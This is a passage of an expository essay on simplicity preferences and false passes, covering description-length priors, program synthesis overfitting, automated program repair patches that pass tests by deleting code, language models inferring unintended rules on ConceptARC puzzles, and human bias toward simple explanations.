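A prior, which gives each rule a probability before any examples arrive, can supply the missing assumption. A description-length prior gives a rule of l bits a probability proportional to 2^(−l), in a language where no description is the beginning of another. If the examples contain no errors, they eliminate the rules that disagree with them and leave the relative odds of the others unchanged. A 20-bit rule that fits is therefore 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable as a 30-bit rule that also fits.

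The simplest rule can be more probable than any other single rule and still probably be wrong. Suppose the shortest rule that fits the examples is 20 bits long, and 5,000 different 30-bit rules also fit. If each extra bit halves a rule's probability, the 30-bit rules together are almost five times as probable as the 20-bit rule. A prediction that weights all the fitting rules by their probability may then differ from the shortest rule's prediction.

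A prior that favours simpler rules assumes that they are more likely to be right, which is the claim in question. Any prior can be turned into a code by giving each rule of probability p a description of about log₂(1/p) bits, so that the most probable rule has the shortest description. Someone who believes that emeralds are "grue" can therefore defend that belief as the simplest in their own code, and the defence is only as good as their reasons for choosing that code.

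A weaker preference for simplicity follows just from the fact that probabilities add up to 1. At most 1,000 rules can have a probability of 0.001 or more, so in an infinite list of rules ordered from simplest to most complex, the probabilities must eventually become tiny. But this restricts only the far end of the list, so the millionth rule may still be more probable than the first.

#### Gilboa and Samuelson's model

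In *Preferring Simplicity*, the economists Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) defend the preference for simple theories without assuming that they are more probable. In their example, two commuters check whether a bus runs in successive twelve-hour periods and record 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means that it runs. Sally chooses the simplest theory, that the bus runs every second period. Lisa cares only about fit and chooses the theory that the record follows the binary digits of 43/128, which also begin 010101 but continue with a 1 and then only zeros. Both theories fit the record perfectly, so the evidence alone gives Lisa no reason to prefer Sally's.

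In the model, an agent predicts a 0 or a 1 in every period, using a theory that fits everything observed so far. The main result has these conditions:

- The process that produces the observations is deterministic.
- The possible processes can be arranged in a list, and the agent can conceive of all of them.
- Every finite record fits at least one process on the list.
- For each theory, only finitely many others are at least as simple.

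An agent who always uses the simplest theory that fits will then have an average success rate of 1 in the long run. Suppose the true process is the thousandth on the list. Each wrong prediction eliminates the theory behind it, so the agent makes at most 999 mistakes, however long the game lasts. An agent who cares only about fit has a success rate of one half, if the choice among fitting theories doesn't favour either prediction. This agent may find the true theory but has no reason to keep it, since many other theories fit equally well.

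Gilboa and Samuelson's result covers a single pattern that unfolds over time, whereas the Occam bound requires independent draws from a fixed source. But the two results share a limitation, because any ordering that meets the last condition would work in the long run, even an arbitrary numbering of theories. Gilboa and Samuelson acknowledge this and add that the ordering could equally reflect plausibility, taste or social norms. Their argument shows that learning needs some ranking of theories besides fit, but not that the ranking must be by length, and it sets no limit on how many mistakes the agent makes before it succeeds.

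An agent may not even need to order its theories. It can also succeed by keeping each theory until that theory fails and then picking another at random, provided the random choice always uses the same weights and gives every theory some chance. The agent has to try every theory eventually and keep the one that works, and preferring the simplest is one convenient way to do both.

The conditions can fail in what the paper calls a simplicity trap. A process could compute the agent's next prediction and do the opposite. For every computable method of prediction, there is a computable process against which the method does no better than chance. If the agent need not be computable, it can limit the damage by guessing at random, instead of relying on the simplest theory, whenever its average success rate falls slightly below one half. With this precaution, preferring simplicity never does worse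 in the long run than relying on fit alone.

In a notebook entry also called *Occam's Razor*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that experience seems to contradict any hope that the truth is simple. He prefers a defence by his friend, the philosopher Kevin Kelly, who treats the razor as advice about how to conduct an inquiry. Kelly argues that people who keep to the simplest theory compatible with the evidence reach the truth faster than those who add needless complications. Shalizi admits that the theorems so far depend on definitions of "complexity" and "faster" that are not entirely convincing, though he expects this can be fixed.

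### Overfitting in program synthesis

If the counting argument is right, a richer programming language will produce more false passes. Padhi and colleagues studied this in the five synthesis tools whose slower searches an earlier section described. In each round, the tool proposes a program that fits the examples collected so far. A verifier then either proves that the program meets the full specification or returns a counterexample, which joins the examples for the next round. A false pass on the examples therefore adds a round, but the verifier keeps the wrong program from becoming the final answer.

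They define the potential for overfitting as the number of expressions in the grammar that fit the examples but violate the specification. Adding expressions to a grammar cannot lower this number, since every wrong expression in the smaller grammar is also in the larger one. They also prove that no deterministic tool of this kind can avoid overfitting entirely. For any number m, once a grammar can express enough different functions, every such tool has some solvable problem that it cannot solve with m counterexamples.

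A circuit with three inputs and one output has eight possible input combinations, so there are 2^8 = 256 functions it could compute. If the grammar can express all of them, each new example halves the number that still fit. After seven examples, two functions remain, and one of them is wrong. If the grammar can express only eight functions, three well-chosen examples may be enough to narrow them to one, but the grammar probably doesn't include the function the user wants.

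The loop-invariant problem whose running times appeared earlier shows this effect. The tool LoopInvGen needed 19 rounds when the grammar allowed only comparisons, 57 when addition and subtraction were added, and 88 with full integer arithmetic. With full arithmetic, it proposed conditions along the way that had little to do with the loop, such as 2y = n. Across all the problems, when a richer grammar led to more rounds, the run was also slower 79% of the time.

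Their remedy is to search small grammars as well as large ones. In the first version, they ran a copy of the tool with each grammar, from the smallest up to the one the user had chosen, and took the first solution found. All five tools had failed more often once the grammar grew beyond a certain point, but with this change the number of failures tended to fall as the grammar grew.

Running several copies takes a lot of computing time, so Padhi and colleagues also built the single search mentioned earlier, which interleaves the grammars. It ranks each combination of a grammar and an expression size by the number of symbols in the grammar raised to the power of the size. For example, it tries expressions of size 4 from a grammar with five symbols (5^4 = 625) before expressions of size 3 from a grammar with ten (10^3 = 1,000). This is close to ranking by description length, because it accounts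 for both the expression's length and the number of available symbols. With the largest grammar, the parallel version typically used about 5.5 times as much total computing time as the single search.

#### How many examples are enough

Many users have no verifier and can provide only examples. Spreadsheet tools, for instance, may write a program from two to four examples. Wang and colleagues used the Occam bound to calculate how many examples such a tool needs, and built the calculation into a system called SynGuar.

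In one of their tasks, the program has to separate the first four words of a text with commas. The tool counts, or at least overestimates, the programs that still fit after each example:

| Examples seen | Programs that still fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^42 |
| 2 | about 10^20 |
| 3 | about 10^12 |
| 4 | 304,128 |
| 6 | 864 |
| 12 | 18 |

After two examples, the tool produced a program that took the first two characters as the first word, because both examples happened to have two characters before the first separator. The tool was still overfitting after nine examples.

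Picking one of the eighteen survivors at random carries no guarantee, since all of them fit the same twelve examples. SynGuar therefore treats the survivors as a new search space and draws fresh examples. For an error rate of 5% and a confidence of 98%, the formula gives 20 · (ln 18 + ln 50), or 137 further examples after rounding up, for a total of 149. If SynGuar had applied the formula after the first example, it would have needed 2,018. The method meets the requirement that the set be fixed before the data are seen, because SynGuar fixes the set of eighteen before drawing the last 137 examples.

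Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the system on text-transformation tasks. They counted a run as correct only if the program was fully equivalent to the intended one, which is stricter than requiring an error rate below 5%.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 16 | 59 |
| Average number of examples | 197 | 357 |
| Correct runs | 481 of 512 | 159 of 177 |
| Correct runs with four random examples | 176 of 512 | 121 of 177 |

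Four examples were enough in about a third of the runs with the first version and two thirds with the second. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but a tool may succeed with far fewer if its language suits the task. Typing 149 examples by hand to split up a column of text is impractical, so the method suits situations in which an existing program can supply the answers. The inputs in these tests were randomly generated or altered strings, and the guarantee holds only for inputs of that kind.

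The second version looks first for programs without an if-then condition, then for programs with one, and then for programs with two. For one task, 213 examples were enough to accept a program without conditions, but the system would have needed about 1,300 to accept a program with one condition and about 2,400 to accept one with two. Among tasks that a program without conditions could solve, choosing a program with one condition would have required 1,166 more examples on average. A user who starts with simple programs can therefore stop sooner if one of them fits. If none does, the system has to search a larger set of programs and needs more examples.

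### Small and large rules on unseen cases

These results concern the size of the search space. Whether the smallest rule within a given space predicts best is a separate question that only experiments can answer. In *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, Hocquette and Cropper (2026) cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's distinction between two readings of Occam's razor. The first is that if two rules predict new cases equally well, the simpler one is better because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is that if two rules fit the known examples equally well, the simpler one is better because it will predict new cases better. Hocquette and Cropper describe the first as widely accepted and the second as generally incorrect.

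Much of the early evidence came from decision trees, which classify a case by applying a series of tests to it. In 1993, Murphy and Pazzani compared trees that fitted the same data and found that slightly larger trees often predicted better than the smallest. In 2007, Esmeir and Markovitch reported evidence in favour of smaller trees.

In 1995, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones described a related problem they called oversearching, in which a more extensive search for rules led to less accurate predictions on many real-world data sets. The false-pass count suggests why. Suppose a good rule is right 80% of the time, and so typically gets 16 of 20 examples right. A useless rule that guesses yes or no at random has about one chance in 5,000 of getting 18 or more right. A search that tries 100 useless rules will probably find none that beats the good rule by that much, but one that tries 10,000 can expect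 to find two. These lucky rules need not be longer than the good one. Zahálka and Železný concluded in 2011 that overfitting depends on how many rules a search tests, not on how complex they are.

In older experiments, the programs often did not find the best rule by their own standard, so the effect of the standard could not be separated from the quality of the search. Hocquette and Cropper avoided this by using Popper, an inductive logic programming system that is guaranteed to find an optimal set of logical rules within its search space. Such a system receives positive examples, negative examples and background facts, and looks for rules that imply the positive examples but not the negative ones. The size of a set of rules is the number of literals in it.

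They compared seven cost functions, which are measures for the system to minimise, on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, including chess endgames, drug design and text editing. The table shows the three that did best overall. Because of ties, more than one could rank first in the same domain.

| What the system minimised | Domains in which it ranked first | Average accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|
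| Errors on the examples | 7 | 88% |
| Errors, with size as a tie-breaker | 15 | 87% |
| Errors plus size (description length) | 10 | 83% |

Using size as a tie-breaker made little difference in most domains. One reason is that the longer rules often contained redundant conditions that did not change their predictions, so the shorter rule was easier to read but no more accurate. In some domains, though, the choice did affect accuracy. Among rules with the fewest errors, choosing the smallest lowered accuracy by 4% on the drug-design tasks and raised it by 1% on the puzzle game Zendo. When the cost function instead first minimised the number of positive examples missed, choosing the smallest rule lowered accuracy by 8% on facts about sports collected from the web and raised it by 3% on text editing.

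Preferring small rules made a statistically significant difference on artificial data sets, where it typically helped, but not on real-world ones. Hocquette and Cropper suggest that artificial data sets often have simple rules behind them. If so, this result largely follows from how the data sets were designed, since puzzle designers usually start from a rule they can state briefly. Small rules were also useful when the solution was recursive, meaning that the rule refers to itself, because a short recursive rule can cover inputs of any length.

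The best measure also depended on the amount of data. With fewer than ten positive examples, breaking ties by size improved accuracy. Minimising the sum of errors and size worked badly with so few examples, because a rule is only worth including if it corrects more errors than it has literals. In a data set about a university department, the best rule by the tie-breaking measure had five literals and covered five positive examples and two negative ones. Compared with having no rule, it removed five errors but added two errors and five literals. This raised the sum by two, so the system minimising the sum learned nothing. With more than 100 positive examples, minimising the sum did better than all the other measures.

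That cost function gives a literal the same weight as a wrong prediction, which is only one of many possible codes. *HyDI* (2026), which combines Popper with a neural network to classify chemical compounds, gives separate weights to the two kinds of error. It varies these weights to produce several sets of rules, then selects among them.

For each task, Hocquette and Cropper compared all seven cost functions on the same search space, which limited the form of the rules. Their experiments therefore measured what a preference for small rules adds to those limits. The Occam bound supports the claim that the limits themselves protect against false passes, but the experiments did not test how much they do.

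## Simple answers that pass the check and are wrong

Suppose a user gives two examples, f(2,5) = 5 and f(1,3) = 3, of a program f(x,y) that should return the larger of its two inputs. The language has x, y, the constants 0 to 9, the comparisons > and =, and "if … then … else", each of which counts as one symbol. A search that tries the shortest candidates first soon reaches y. This program matches both examples, so the search returns it, even though it ignores x.

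A third example, f(4,1) = 4, rules out y, which gives 1. No candidate shorter than six symbols passes all three examples, and the shortest solution has six.

| Candidate | Symbols | Passes two examples | Passes all three | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | yes | no | no |
| if x > y then x else y | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| if x > 3 then x else y | 6 | yes | yes | no |
| if x = 2 then 5 else if x = 1 then 3 else 4 | 11 | yes | yes | no |

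The candidate in the last row is a lookup table. It grows by five symbols with each new example, while the solution stays at six, so preferring short candidates helps the user avoid it. The same preference selects y when there are only two examples.

A shortest-first search returns a wrong answer whenever some false pass is shorter than every solution. It may also do so when a false pass is the same length as the shortest solution. With all three examples, for instance, it might return "if x > 3 then x else y", which gives 1 for f(2,1).

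Adding correct examples can rule out wrong candidates but never a solution, so the shortest wrong candidate that passes the check can get longer while the shortest solution stays the same. Only finitely many wrong candidates are as short as that solution or shorter, and each gives a wrong result on at least one input. Adding one such input for each of them, with its correct result, would therefore guarantee that the shortest candidate that passes is correct.

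If the user can state the full requirement (here, that the result is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them), a verifier can supply these examples as counterexamples. Without a full specification, the search can compare the candidates that still pass and prompt the user for the correct output on an input where they disagree. The table shows the outputs of four six-symbol candidates on three inputs the user could be asked about. All four candidates pass the original three examples.

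| Candidate | f(9,0) | f(2,1) | f(3,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| if x > y then x else y | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| if x > 3 then x else y | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| if 2 > y then x else y | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| if x > y then 4 else y | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The answer f(9,0) = 9 removes only the last candidate, but f(3,2) = 3 removes all three wrong ones. Another wrong candidate, "if x > 2 then x else y", still fits that answer, so the search would need another one.

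### Patches that delete code

Automated program repair is the best-documented case of false passes in practice. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It tries many changes to the program and accepts one if the changed program passes every test. Three early tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, reportedly fixed half or more of the defects their developers tried them on.

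Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, rechecked the patches.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects reportedly fixed | 55 of 105 | 24 of 24 | 54 of 105 |
| Defects with a patch that really passed the tests | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Passing patches equivalent to a single deletion | 104 of 110 | 37 of 44 | 22 of 27 |

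Much of the gap between the first two rows came from tests that accepted any output as long as the program ended with exit code 0, the signal for a normal finish. The patches behind the gap between the second and third rows gave the right output on every test input, but usually by removing a feature that the tests barely used. Some deleted a line or a block, and others inserted a return or exit statement that kept the remaining code from running. The side effects included new security holes, such as buffer overflows.

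These faulty patches were simpler than the correct ones, at least in effect. Earlier researchers had asked why GenProg found simple patches for bugs that people had fixed with complex ones. Qi and colleagues answer that the bugs needed complex patches and that GenProg's simple ones were wrong.

However, the tools had no instruction to prefer simple patches. GenProg scores a patch by the number of tests it passes. Most of the programs initially failed only one test, so the score could not show whether a patch was getting closer to a fix. The search was therefore not much better than random, and deletions are easy to find by chance.

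Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that comes close to a pure preference for simple patches. Kali can only delete a line or block, force a condition to be true or false, or insert a return statement. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for three of them, which is at least as good as any of the three more elaborate tools. The researchers do not recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but they think developers can use its patches to locate defects.

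When Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again, it found no patches. One likely reason is that its search space contained few correct ones. The search space of a later tool, SPR, contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches are also in GenProg's. A larger search space does not stop wrong patches from passing, though. Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury found in *Angelix* that many of SPR's passing patches still deleted functionality.

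A user can detect such patches by holding some tests back. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting on programs written by students, using one set of tests to guide the repair tool and an independent set to evaluate its patches. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break further tests as to fix them. But the tools did no worse than the novice programmers in the study, who also overfit.

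Generating extra tests automatically has had less success. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports an experiment on 224 bugs in Java programs. The added tests often changed which patch the tool produced but were not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones. New inputs are easy to generate, but each test also needs the right output. For behaviour that already works, the old program's output can be used, so generated tests help to catch patches that break something. For the faulty behaviour, the old output is wrong, so the right one has to come from somewhere else.

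### The smallest program and the smallest change

A repair tool can prefer the smallest repaired program or the smallest change to the existing one, and these preferences can select different patches. In *DirectFix* (2015), Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury argue for the smallest change because developers read a patch before accepting it, and a small one takes less work to review. They also propose that a small change is less likely to break what the program already does correctly.

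One example from Mechtaev and colleagues is a function that checks whether a character occurs in a string. Its loop stops one character too early, so it misses a match in the last position. Each of the three tests looks for "?" or "!" in a string that contains it, so the expected answer is always TRUE. Mechtaev and colleagues compare the repairs in the last two rows of the table, but all four repairs pass the three tests.

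| Repair | Length of repaired program | Change to the original | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return TRUE immediately | Much shorter | Removes the whole loop | No |
| Replace the final FALSE with TRUE | The same | One symbol | No |
| Return TRUE if the character is "?" or "!" | Longer | Replaces a condition | No |
| Let the loop run one step further | The same | One symbol | Yes |

Preferring the smallest program selects the first repair, which has the same fault as the program y in the earlier example. Preferring the smallest change leaves a tie between the second and fourth repairs. The third repair, which hard-codes the test answers, loses to the correct repair under either preference because it is longer and changes more of the original. One more test rules out all three wrong repairs, since searching for "?" in "abc" should give FALSE and they all give TRUE.

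Choosing the smallest change often works better than choosing the smallest program because the existing program contains information that the tests lack. It is usually almost right, and programmers wrote it with the full requirement in mind. The smallest change is also the shortest description of the new program for someone who already has the old one.

But the result depends on how the tool measures a change. "Delete lines 10 to 60" is a short instruction, so a tool that counts edits may still favour deletions. DirectFix measures how much of the program's original structure survives, which makes deleting 50 lines a large change. It works as follows:

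1. It translates the program and the tests into a logical formula. Because the program fails a test, nothing can satisfy the formula.
2. It breaks the program's expressions into variables, constants and operators, and records how they connect.
3. It requires every test to pass but allows the solver to cut existing connections and add new parts.
4. The solver looks for a way to pass the tests that cuts as few connections as possible.

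This finds the smallest change without generating every possible repair. Mechtaev and colleagues tested DirectFix on 98 faulty versions of standard test programs and on nine real bugs in GNU Coreutils, a set of basic command-line tools. It produced a repair for 59% of them, and 56% of those repairs were equivalent to the known correct fix. SemFix, an earlier tool that chooses where to make a change before looking for one, matched the correct fix less than a third as often. DirectFix's repairs also broke fewer of the tests that had not been used to find the repair.

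These results are much better than GenProg's, but the tasks were easier. The programs were small, and when DirectFix could not process a whole program, the researchers told it which functions to examine. Preferring the smallest change also works poorly when the right fix is large. Qi and colleagues report that 36 of the 105 defects in GenProg's benchmark were deliberate changes to what the program did, not bugs. Correct human patches usually modified the program's logic or added to it.

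Besides size, patches can be ranked by how much they change the program's behaviour and how closely they resemble patches written by people (Mechtaev, Gao and colleagues, 2017). Preferring the smaller change in behaviour would break the tie in the string example, because replacing FALSE with TRUE changes the result for every character that is absent from the string, while the correct repair changes it only when the sole match is in the last position. Resemblance to human patches also helps. Prophet, a tool that learned from a large collection of successful human patches, found correct patches for 14 of the defects in GenProg's benchmark, compared with GenProg's two.

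### Unintended rules in puzzles

Language models now write patches too, and developers commonly check those patches by running tests. A model can write a long special case as easily as it can delete a line, so a wrong answer that passes may be longer or shorter than the correct one. Wrong answers of both kinds occur in experiments with ConceptARC, a collection of visual puzzles.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) presents puzzles that cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids and how an unknown rule transforms them. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The paper warns that one correct answer does not show that the solver has grasped the concept, since the solver may have used another strategy that works on that grid.

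Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* by asking three models for the rule as well as the grid. When the models received the grids as text and could run Python programs, OpenAI's o3 gave the correct grid 76% of the time, compared with 73% for people who saw the grids as images. But for about 27% of its correct grids, o3 gave a rule other than the intended one. Most of these rules fitted the demonstrations through an accidental pattern, and the rest did not fit them. The share was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people.

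The comparison with people is rough. The researchers could not classify 19% of the rules people gave with correct grids, and excluding these raises the human figure to about 9%. Classifying a rule also takes judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of a sample. A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, although Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases they checked.

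Beger and colleagues did not compare the lengths of the rules, but their examples include both longer and shorter ones:

| Puzzle | Intended rule | Model's rule | Length of model's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of colours | Output the middle colour | Find the rarest colours, sort them by code number and output the second | Longer |
| Repeating pattern | Output one copy of the pattern | A five-step procedure that computes the periods of rows and columns | Much longer |
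| Stack of shapes | Find the bottom shape | Find the colour that fills the smallest share of the box around it | Similar |
| Lines of different orientation | Place a blue line according to their orientation | Check whether blue is already in the grid | Probably shorter |

A preference for short rules would have favoured the intended rule in the first two puzzles, as long as the language had words for "middle" and "pattern". It would have made little difference in the third puzzle, and would probably have favoured the wrong rule in the last.

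Which rule counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, as with "grue". The models received each colour as a number from 0 to 9, so "the largest number" was simple to express. Someone looking at the coloured grid has no reason to think of it. Human rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. The puzzles' designers assume that the right rule is a simple combination of concepts that come naturally to people, so the shortest rule that uses the colours' numbers may not be the one they intended.

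More test grids would expose many of the accidental rules. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles of the same kind. They tested eight models with publicly available weights on 1,600 puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. If each puzzle had just one of those grids, chosen at random, the model would pass 63% of the time, and in almost two thirds of those cases it would fail at least one of the other nine.

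A model can find the right rule but apply it incorrectly, so a wrong grid does not always mean that the rule was wrong. In Beger and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 stated the intended rule for 30% of the text grids it got wrong, and o3 did so for 9%.

Additional demonstrations can also help a model find the right rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small model, with about 18 million parameters, on the puzzles' own demonstrations. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids on 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it did so on 58%, more than any of the much larger models, although those had seen only three. The researchers suggest that with only three demonstrations, the model learns partial rules or shortcuts.

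Even many tests may not expose a wrong rule if they all share the same coincidence. In the puzzle with the stack of shapes, the rule about the sparsest colour also gives the right answer on the puzzle's other test grids. A designer would need a grid in which the bottom shape is not the sparsest to expose this rule, and would have to think of the rule, or have a program propose it, to know to include such a grid.

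### Why people accept simple but wrong answers

A person reviewing candidate answers may also favour the simplest one, even when the evidence points to another. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. The alien could have either one disease that caused both symptoms or two diseases that caused one each. When students were not told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

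Lombrozo then told 144 other students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, and 250 and 220 had the other two. The probability of the single disease is then 50/750, or 6.7%. If the other two diseases occur independently, the probability of having both is (250/750) × (220/750), or 9.8%. Having both is about 1.5 times as likely as having the single disease, yet 61% of the students chose the single disease. The table gives the results for five of the eight versions, each with 18 students.

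| Odds of one disease against two | Chose one disease |
|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% |
| 2 to 3 | 61% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% |

The students did take the frequencies into account, but they seem to have started with a strong preference for the simpler explanation. Lombrozo estimates that the two-disease explanation had to be about four times as probable as the simpler one before half the students would choose it. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 6.

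Poor arithmetic does not explain the result well. In a separate question, 69% of the students correctly calculated the probability of two events occurring together, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the two-disease explanation. Beliefs about whether diseases occur together do not explain it either. Lombrozo and Rutstein (2004), in *Simplicity in Explanation*, found that most people thought having one disease made a similar one less likely, while having read one book made reading a similar one more likely. But when the researchers replaced the diseases with books and the symptoms with facts learned from them, 46% of people chose the simpler explanation, the same share as with diseases.

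Choosing a simple explanation may also distort how people remember the evidence. In another of Lombrozo's experiments, 108 students watched a series of aliens test positive or negative for each disease, and later estimated how common the diseases were. At odds of 1 to 10, about 7% of the aliens had the single disease. Students who had chosen it as the explanation estimated 29% on average, while those who had chosen two diseases estimated 10%. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant at these odds alone, but it was when Lombrozo combined these results with those at odds of 1 to 2.

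Clearer evidence largely removed the preference. When Lombrozo told students how many aliens had each pair of diseases, only 17% chose the single disease at odds of 2 to 3, down from 61%. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had less effect; 46% still chose the single disease. People seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they cannot easily tell which explanation is more probable.

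Later work suggests that the preference extends beyond explanations. Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes seven experiments by Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison of the University of Waterloo, with 2,820 participants in total. Participants judged simple and complex ways of producing an outcome, either as explanations of why it happened or as methods for bringing it about. They preferred the simple ones in both cases, which the researchers attribute to a general liking for efficiency. When participants also learned how common or reliable the causes were, the preference often shrank or reversed.

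These experiments concern the number of causes in a short story, so the factor of four may not apply to proofs or programs. But there is a sign of the same problem in program repair. An earlier study found that developers could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as patches written by people, and with less effort. Code that does less is easier to maintain, and Qi and colleagues point out that most GenProg patches only deleted functionality. They also point out that nothing in the study indicates that the developers noticed the patches were wrong.

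Judges can also be biased towards longer answers. Lombrozo cites an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people thought the Soviet Union was more likely to invade Poland and the United States to then break off diplomatic relations with it than the United States was to break off relations at all. Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone, but the invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story more convincing. Language models that grade other models' answers also tend to favour longer ones, and some benchmarks adjust their scores for length. A reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence for an answer of any length unless the reviewer has checked what the answer does.

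A search program can make that check easier by reporting several passing candidates of different complexity, with an input on which their outputs differ. For the first two examples of the larger-number task, it would report both y and "if x > y then x else y", and show that they give 1 and 4 on the input (4,1). Listing the programs alone might not be enough, since the user may already favour y. The input plays the same role as the figures for pairs of diseases in Lombrozo's experiment, although she did not test this on programs. The user must also be able to reject every candidate, because all those that pass may be wrong, as most of GenProg's patches were.
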